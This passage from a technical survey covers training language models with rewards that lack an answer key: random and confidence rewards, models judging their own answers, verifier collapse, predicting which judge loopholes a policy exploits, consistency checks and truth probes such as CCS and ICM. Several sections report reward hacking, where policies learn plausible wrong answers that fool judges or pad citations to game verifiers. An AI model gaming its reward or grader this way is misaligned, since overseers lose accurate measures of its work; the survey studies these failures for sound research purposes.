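In all these comparisons, an accuracy gain counts as evidence that the reward carried information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that inference in *Spurious Rewards* by rewarding responses according to a coin flip. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards and measured its gains on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
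|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Without the coin-flip run, the 27-point gain from majority vote would look like strong evidence that the votes were informative. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, gold rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

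The effect depends strongly on the model. Random and deliberately wrong rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

### Why random rewards can help

If rewards are independent of the responses, their updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from such rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%. At that setting, a token with probability 0.10 can rise only to 0.12 before the rule applies. A token at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the rule never limits its rise. Clipping can therefore favour whatever the model already does often.

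In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python code in its reasoning without running it. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. More frequent use of code would explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, so something else must have improved too. These figures imply a starting accuracy of 49.4%, and if every response had used code with the same success rate, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

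Memorized test questions may explain part of the gains. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also finds that the untrained model does about as well without the prompt template, which suggests that much of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

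Memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems, starting from checkpoints from different points in its original training. Early checkpoints barely improved even with gold rewards, and later ones improved only with gold rewards. For checkpoints saved after the original training switched to a more selective data mixture, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

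*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping is too weak to matter and that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It also argues that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested this by training two checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9, so response quality can't explain the difference.

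Chance played a large part. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. No one could identify that run without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

### Confidence rewards against the control

Jin and colleagues ran the random control for two of their models. With a longer response limit than before, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward, and 18.5% with gold rewards. On AIME 2024, it did better with random rewards than with any of the four confidence rewards. A 7-billion-parameter coding model did about equally well with random and confidence rewards.

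In their most impressive result, self-certainty brought Qwen3-4B to 41.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% for gold rewards, and the advantage lasted until the run ended at step 105. But there was no random-reward run on the same model, so it's impossible to say how much of this came from the confidence signal.

Zhao and colleagues report better evidence for self-certainty. In their comparison, random rewards caused a collapse while self-certainty gave stable improvements, so self-certainty probably carries some information. The method also worked on Llama and OLMo models. How much information it carries may depend on the task, since Zhao and colleagues trained on mathematical problems and Jin and colleagues did not.

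Besides random rewards, another useful baseline is the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that trained models should at least beat this baseline, which requires no training.

### When confidence tracks correctness

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. For confidence to work as a reward, it has to distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question, which a calibrated model's confidence may not do. Suppose a model is 90% confident in every response to easy questions and 30% confident in every response to hard ones, and is right exactly that often. It is perfectly calibrated, but for any given question, its confidence is the same whether the response is right or wrong.

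In practice the scores in a group would differ slightly, and GRPO would divide those differences by their small standard deviation, producing full-sized advantages. A majority-vote reward stops producing updates on a question once all responses agree, but confidence scores almost never tie. This may be one reason confidence rewards keep changing a model after it has settled on its answers.

For a small amount of optimization, the optimal-policy formula gives the condition for improvement directly. If the model is right with probability p on a question, then

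change in accuracy ≈ (1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average score of correct responses − average score of wrong ones)

Accuracy rises at first if correct responses score higher on average than wrong ones. With more optimization, the highest-scoring responses matter most, and the average can be misleading. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct and score 0.6, 45% are wrong and score 0.3, and 5% are wrong and score 0.9. Correct responses average 0.60 and wrong ones 0.36, but the highest-scoring responses are wrong.

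| Drift penalty β | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises and then falls, even though no response's score changes. Optimization also reverses the relation between confidence and correctness. At β = 0.1, most of the unconfident wrong responses are gone, so the average wrong response scores 0.89 while the correct ones still score 0.60. Testing the reward on the starting model would have shown a positive correlation and missed the problem. These results fit the single-question experiments by He and colleagues, in which the outcome seemed to depend on whether the highest-scoring response was usually correct.

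With a live scorer, the scores change as well. Jin and colleagues compared the confidence of right and wrong programs after 105 steps of training. Self-certainty training had raised confidence in both, and confidence separated them less well than in a model trained with gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite on MATH-500, where self-certainty training gave the best separation. The two results may come from different stages of the same process, since the code model was already past its peak. Both comparisons pool responses to many questions, so part of the separation may only reflect that models are more confident on easy questions.

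Rewards can train calibration if they penalize confident mistakes. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies models that state a confidence c between 0 and 1 along with each answer. One of the rewards it analyses is 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right and making that chance as high as possible. A reward equal to c would be highest at c = 1 for every question.

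A reward that penalizes overconfidence can still encourage wrong answers. Without the extra 1 for a correct answer, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero earns almost the maximum. Tan and colleagues found that models do learn to answer some questions wrongly under rewards with this kind of flaw. Sound versions of the reward prevent this, but computing them requires the answer key that a confidence reward is supposed to replace.

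## The model as judge of its own answers

A model can also supply its own reward by reading a finished answer and writing a verdict on it. This works even for essays and advice, which have no final answer to vote on. But a convincing wrong answer can mislead the judge, and when the judge is the policy itself, training can also change how it grades.

### Self-rewarding language models

Developers who train on human preferences usually fit a reward model to people's choices between responses and then freeze it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) objected that a frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does, and that human data limits its quality from the start. They proposed using one model to write and judge responses, hoping that learning to follow instructions would also make it a better judge.

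"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 grading examples, selected because their grades agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, produced the model for the next round.

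After two such rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model's own judgments also improved, with their agreement with human rankings of response pairs rising from 78.7% to 81.7%. But most of the total improvement in its judging came from the human-filtered grading examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before any self-training.

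The average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and longer responses tend to get higher grades whether or not they are better. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

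### An audit with hidden answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested for reward hacking with a hidden anchor, a set of correct answers that neither the judge nor the training used. The test compared the judge's pass rate with the policy's true accuracy, measured against these answers.

If a is the accuracy, the judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

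pass rate = a · (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − a) · false-accept rate

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) · false-accept rate − a · false-reject rate

A policy can therefore widen the gap just by making its wrong answers more acceptable to the judge, even if it still correctly answers every question it used to get right.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and judged them without a reference answer. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question. Over two rounds of this process, which Zhou calls self-play, the pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

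Before training, 79% of the answers were wrong. The judge accepted 65% of those and rejected about 4% of the correct ones, so its acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or about 0.51. Training widened this gap to 0.74.

Two controls help locate the cause. On a subset of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the starting judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. Since this judge hadn't changed, the wrong answers must have become more convincing. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answers, the gap stayed the same and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

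That small gain also shows how little the policy could learn in this setup, even from correct rewards. Zhou had deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a short answer in a fixed format. When real improvement is hard, training probably pushes the policy more toward persuading the judge.

### What changes when the model can reason

With reasoning turned on, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the actual accuracy was only about 0.09 after self-play, in a single run on a related set of problems. Accuracy started at 0.84, and since the pass rate can't exceed 1, the gap couldn't exceed the 0.16 share of wrong answers. The judge still accepted 54% of those wrong answers, so reasoning kept the gap small mainly by making wrong answers rarer.

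The gap can still be large when the task is hard for a reasoning model. On recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-1.7B was right only 30% of the time with reasoning, and its pass rate exceeded its accuracy by 0.28 before any training. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each problem and submit one that it judged correct. The gap grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with sixteen (these figures also count outputs that the first comparison excludes), while the share of submitted programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

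Results also varied between model families and between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, self-play inflated the pass rate in three of five runs and left it roughly unchanged in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, probably because, as judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

### Wrong answers that convince other judges

Judges not used in training also missed the errors that self-play produced. The table shows one of the three runs with Qwen3-4B.

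| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted an answer only if all three judges did, yet it still passed 55% of the wrong answers, hardly fewer than Llama alone. This was the panel's best run, and its average over the three runs was 65%. The wrong answers it accepted looked clean but contained faulty arithmetic. They were slightly shorter than before and didn't rely on padding or formatting tricks.

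If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted about 47% of wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). Zhou explains why the actual rate was higher with a model much like Eckhardt and Lee's account of coincident failures, but with plausibility in place of difficulty. In this model, each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, so the judges tend to accept the same errors. A policy that learns to write more plausible errors therefore makes every judge more likely to accept them. Changing the voting rule doesn't help if an extra vote to accept can never turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection.

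Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, accepted 56% of them before training and 85% after.

A stronger judge is therefore only a partial remedy. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that store inflated scores for their own past work. It proposes that the scores of a judge meant to correct this should track real success, and that the judge's errors should have little correlation with the inflation. The paper tests judges from another developer, as well as a verifier that looks up external evidence and so has information the model lacks.

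### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison and could accept only a match. This method needs no reference answer. In a test using Qwen3-4B on 128 questions, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when it was told to solve the problem itself and reject whenever it was unsure. It could see the policy's answer in both cases.

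A judge that works out its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-accept rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those questions:

false-accept rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when acting as a judge, which puts the limit near 7%. The 71.9% is about ten times that limit, so the judge that was told to solve the problem can't have been comparing the policy's answer with an independent one. Either the displayed answer influenced the judge's calculation, or the judge never really did the calculation.

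Committing first may not explain all of the improvement. The same model answered only about 20% of the questions correctly as the policy but 93% as a solver, so it must have had much more opportunity to work through the problem as a solver. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to begin with the score. On code, where the ordinary judge could write much more, committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge only from 0.38 to 0.23.

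The method also depends on a capable judge. On the same programs, it widened the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of the solutions that judge committed to were wrong.

A judge that commits to its own answer first is in effect a second solver, and the policy is rewarded for agreeing with it. This is safe when the judge is right far more often than the policy. If the two are the same model and can reason at equal length, they will share errors, as a model's samples do in a majority vote.

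Zhou also used the method as a training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. This fits the small gain from exact-match rewards.

The answer must also be one that a program can match. Essays, open-ended advice and judgments about whether an attack succeeded usually have no single answer.

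### A verifier that learns to say yes

In Zhou's experiments, the policy exploited a judge even though the judge's weights were fixed. A verifier whose weights change can also change its verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this with instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. A language model supplied the reward, while the program measured the true success rate.

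Before training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The verifier answers each question about a response, and the basic reward is the share of yes answers. A response that meets two of three requirements earns about 0.67.

If the policy and the verifier share weights θ, the expected reward for a prompt is the sum over responses y of π_θ(y) · R_θ(y), where π is the probability of the response and R its reward. Its derivative has two parts:

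Σ R_θ(y) · ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) · ∇R_θ(y)

When a model judges its own answers, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts. The first raises the probability of responses that already score well. The second raises the scores of responses that the policy already writes, which makes the verifier more lenient. If the verifier is frozen, the second part is zero. GRPO normally computes only the first part, because it treats each reward as a fixed number. But if the policy and verifier share weights, updating the policy also changes the verifier, and nothing in the objective counteracts a drift toward approving more answers.

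Dash and colleagues call the end state always-yes collapse. The verifier approves nearly every item, so the rewards become nearly equal and learning stops.

A 7-billion-parameter model based on Command R7B was trained with the policy as its own live verifier. Its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. An uninformative verifier alone would have left accuracy unchanged, so the policy probably also learned to write worse responses before the rewards became nearly equal.

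Using the initial model as a fixed verifier avoided this fall but did not improve accuracy, which was 73.8% after 200 steps. This is consistent with the other cause that Dash et al. identify, the biases that the verifier shares with the policy from the start.

### Keeping the verifier strict

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards to live self-verification:

- **Repeated verdicts.** The verifier answers each checklist question several times, which reduces the noise in the reward.
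- **Verifier training.** The shared model also trains as a verifier, partly on examples with known labels and partly on the policy's own recent responses. A recent response counts as a positive example for an item if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes, and as a negative one if at most 37.5% are.
- **A penalty for yes.** When a response fails at least one item, the penalty discourages any yes verdicts it received. Responses that pass every item are exempt.

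The labelled examples give the verifier a standard that doesn't depend on the policy. The policy's recent responses expose the verifier to the errors it currently has to detect, but the labels for those responses come from the verifier's own votes, so they can't correct a mistake the verifier makes consistently.

With all three safeguards, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The table compares this with other sources of reward, including two larger open-weight models from OpenAI. Dash et al. measured the runs at different lengths, so only results in the same column are directly comparable.

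| Source of the reward | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy, live | – | – | 55.1 | – |
| The policy, live, with safeguards | 77.0 | – | – | – |
| The initial model, fixed | – | 73.8 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 82.4 | – | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 84.0 | – | 85.0 |
| Rule-based check | – | 87.2 | – | 88.9 |

The safeguards probably help, but the evidence is thin. A 3-point gain is about 17 of 541 prompts, and each safeguard contributed less than that. Adding the policy's recent responses raised accuracy from 75.6% to 76.3%, and increasing the number of verdicts from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. The main uncertainty is whether the safeguards would still work after 400 steps, when the unprotected run had lost 19 points.

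The external verifiers did much better despite frequent errors. When GPT-OSS-20B used a checklist to judge responses from the initial model, it accepted 28% of unmet requirements and rejected 13% of met ones. When it gave one verdict on the whole response, it accepted 34% of failures and rejected 52% of successes. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the overall verdict also covers content that the rules don't check. The checklist was still the better reward, reaching 84.2% compared with 80.8% for the single verdict. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% compared with 85.0%.

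Better checklists also raised accuracy. With GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, accuracy after 200 steps was 75.1% with checklists written by the initial policy, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. The 77.0% result therefore depends on outside help from both the labelled examples and a stronger model's checklists.

### A task that includes its own check

Self-verification has improved a policy more steadily when the task supplies the information needed to check an answer. The clearest case is Countdown, the number puzzle that He and colleagues used. Their verification prompt contains the target, the allowed numbers and the proposed expression, so the model only has to confirm that the expression uses each number once and equals the target.

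This explains why the model could judge well without first solving the puzzle. One of the two prompts forbids it to look for a solution. Many expressions can reach the same target, so a judge that compared answers with its own solution would reject many correct ones. A GSM8K question contains no comparable test of a proposed answer, so the judge has to do most of the solution itself before it can check one.

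The model still had to follow the instructions reliably. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of the two verification prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The temporary exploitation around step 200 suggests that the base model made mistakes in simple arithmetic checks. He et al. trained on only 4,000 puzzles, so the result doesn't show that longer runs would stay stable.

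### Learning to grade proofs

Mathematical proofs are much harder to check than puzzle solutions. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model to verify proofs before relying on its verdicts.

Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 0 for fundamentally flawed, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 1 for complete and rigorous. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and theirs. A verifier could therefore get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while describing errors that weren't there.

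To close the loophole, the mathematicians also scored the verifier's written analyses. These scores were used to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors were real, and its assessment became part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of scoring accuracy.

The policy then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. With s as the verifier's score for the proof, s′ as the policy's own score, and m as the quality of its written assessment, its reward was

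0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

The policy's score for its own proof never directly sets the reward, so the policy gains nothing simply by rating itself highly. If the verifier scores the proof 0, a policy that rates the proof perfect earns 0, while one that also rates it 0 and explains the failure well earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The outer verifier can still be wrong.

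Training alternated between the verifier and the policy. Each new policy started from the latest verifier's weights, but the verifier had its own training stage with labelled proofs. That stage could correct verifier errors that the policy had begun to exploit.

Expert labels became less necessary over time. In the last two rounds, the verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and several meta-verification checks tested each reported error. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed these checks, that score became the label. A proof with no confirmed errors got a 1, and the system discarded unclear cases. The researchers say these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no error rate.

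The final competition results are stronger evidence than the model's own scores because human experts graded them. The system solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then refining the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

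These results show that a trained verifier can supply a useful reward on a difficult task, though they don't measure how much of the improvement came from self-verification. Shao, Luo and colleagues didn't report a run with a live, unprotected verifier, or track false accepts against expert grades during training. The method also started with labels that a purely self-supplied reward wouldn't have.

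### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

A developer who has to use an imperfect judge would like to know before training which of its errors will matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple prediction. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they define the trick's exposure as

exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × false-accept rate for the trick

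In a training step with 256 responses, a trick that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 5.1 times. Another that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first should become dominant sooner, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank the second as more dangerous.

The test consisted of 36 training runs with seven judges and 14 known types of worthless response, such as bare claims of correctness. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the trick with the highest false-accept rate would have been right in 6 of those runs, and choosing the most frequent trick would have been right in 2. In six further runs, predictions recorded before training were correct about which trick would take hold and in which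 period.

A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, yet the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard questions. The model its developers had built it from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but the policy exploited that model in only one run.

Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of roughly √((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of responses accepted in its group. Judges initially accepted about a fifth of responses on hard questions and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so a response that tricked the judge received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard question as on an easy one.

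Exposure predicts which trick the policy exploits first, but not always which one it ends up using. Once one trick appears in most responses, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it, provided the policy still occasionally produces that other trick. Blocking the first trick may delay exploitation only briefly. In two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the previously dominant trick, exploitation began with a different one only 10 and 20 steps later.

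The test was also artificial in some ways. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never used these tricks on its own, so the researchers added them to its earlier training data. The judges were separate models with fixed weights that could see the correct answer, so the predictions may not carry over to a model that judges its own answers as it trains.

The harder problem is that measuring exposure requires a list of tricks. The errors in Zhou's experiment were ordinary wrong answers with plausible working, which no such list would contain. For these, Zhou uses a broader risk score, the initial false-accept rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers. This gives the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted, which is close to an exposure score for all errors. The tested settings' order by this score matched their order by how badly self-play inflated their pass rates,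 but calculating it requires a sample of questions with known answers.

Some failures can be predicted from the verifier's design. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain the decisions of rule-based systems. The verifiers used in training had deliberate flaws, while an exact verifier scored every output. One flawed verifier checked whether an explanation cited sufficient evidence. The policy exploited it by padding its explanations with extra citations, as the researchers had predicted before training.

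## Consistency between related questions as reward

A trainer can reward a model for answering related questions consistently, whereas a judge grades one answer at a time. The model answers a question and an edited version of it, and a program checks whether the second answer relates to the first as the edit requires. Rephrasing a question should leave the answer unchanged, negating a statement should reverse its truth value, and adding a $3 item to a shopping basket should raise the total by $3. Software testers without an answer key often compare answers in the same way, using metamorphic relations such as sin(x) = sin(π − x).

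### Which errors a relation excludes

Suppose a model has to work out the total cost of a basket. The table shows how three wrong methods fare under three relations.

| Wrong method | Reorder the items: same total | Double every price: total doubles | Add one $3 item: total rises by $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 0 | passes | passes | fails |
| Always adds $5 too much | passes | fails | passes |
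| Ignores quantities | passes | passes | passes |

A consistency check exposes an error only when editing the question affects the wrong answer differently from the right one. A model that gives every question the same answer passes any check that requires two answers to match. Requiring the answer to change doesn't always help, because a model that always answers 0 passes a check that requires the answer to double. A method that ignores quantities can also pass every check if none of the edits involves a quantity.

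The relation also has to be valid, or the reward will penalize correct answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "good" to "excellent" in a movie review. A model that labels the sentiment should still answer "positive", but a model that rates it from 1 to 10 could reasonably give the second version a higher score.

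### How many errors relations catch

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report the largest set of measurements in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all fairly old models now. Each of about 561,000 tests compared the answer to a source question with the answers to edited versions of that question.

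The models violated the relation in 18% of tests. The researchers inspected 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Bad edits were the most common cause of false alarms. In one case, a program that was supposed to add a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from errors in comparing answers, such as failing to recognize that two differently worded responses both meant the answer is unknown.

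Because the source questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also compare the relations with an answer key. The percentages are rounded.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These relations would work poorly as a reward for the source answer because they accept 73% of wrong answers. Keeping only the source answers that pass the check raises the share that are right from 63% to 66%. For natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and the program can compare labels exactly, the share rises only from 71% to 72%.

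These figures make the relations look slightly worse than they are. When the source answer is right and the relation fails, the model has often made a real mistake on the edited question, which is useful to a tester. The averages also mix good relations with poor ones. One of the better relations swaps two entities, so if the model says Ann is Bob's mother, it should give the opposite relationship when asked about Bob and Ann. The models violated this relation in 80% of tests, and Cho and colleagues list it among those with many violations and few false alarms. Relations that require only that the answer change are less reliable. For example, removing keywords should change the answer, and the models failed that test 39% of the time, but sometimes the remaining text still supports the original answer.

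Hermes 2 wrote many of the edits and was also one of the models tested, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the results. In training, a policy that writes its own edits could earn reward by making them trivial.

### A search for truth using negation

A relation can also apply to a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model represents as true even when its written answers are false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations without changing the language model.

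1. The method writes each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. It records the model's activations for each version. From every "Yes" version it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions, and it treats the "No" versions the same way.
3. The probe converts the results into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.
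4. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the loss below, averaged over all questions.

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would reduce this term to 0, so the second term penalizes uncertain outputs and adds 0.25 per question for that probe. For a probe that always outputs 0, the second term is 0 but the first is 1.

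A probe could also reach zero loss by classifying every "Yes" version as true and every "No" version as false, based only on the last word. Subtracting each group's average prevents this, because a linear probe then gives both groups the same average score before the scores are converted to probabilities.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers, corrected for any bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

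The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two classes means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set. This choice uses one bit of outside information, comparable to the single known value that the linearity test requires. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, using statements joined by "and".

### Arbitrary features with perfect scores

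Consistency under negation turns out to be a very weak requirement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, however silly, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

For 20 questions there are about a million such rules, and all of them get a perfect score. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. For any probe and any other way of labelling the questions, there is a probe with exactly the same loss that produces those labels. (This one uses a symmetrical version of the loss.)

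The theorems show only that these probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to represent most of them, and training might still favour probes that track truth. So Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS had classified the reviews well before the change, but afterwards its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's stated opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

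Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent Alice's opinion. A third experiment is harder to explain that way. In the example questions, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism, and the prompt did not state her opinion on the final question. Nearly half the CCS probes still gave the wrong answer Alice would give on company questions, while doing well on other topics.

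The consistency loss may not have been responsible for the original results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, has no consistency term, but its predictions agreed with those of CCS more often than their accuracies would explain. Farquhar and colleagues also cite an analysis of the original data in which PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS. The results seem to come mostly from comparing the "Yes" and "No" versions, which makes truth stand out when nothing more prominent differs between them.

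Adding more logical relations might rule out the "Banana" feature, but probably not Alice's opinion. A language model has to predict text by people with many beliefs, and the beliefs of any consistent person satisfy the same rules of logic as the truth. Burns has argued that a model contains few enough such features that people could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, covering different political groups, cultures and superstitions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately. This helps with features that form visible groups, but it doesn't give the remaining direction any special connection to truth.

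### Labels that predict one another

A later method from Anthropic gets much better results by using the pretrained model's own expectations along with logic. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a labelled dataset as

score = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

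Here xᵢ is an example, such as a mathematics question with a proposed solution, and yᵢ is its label, true or false. The first part measures how well the model can predict each label after reading the others. Contradictions are simple, such as two different answers to the same question both being marked true. α sets the balance between the two parts.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It also occasionally keeps a change that doesn't improve the score, which helps it escape poor solutions.

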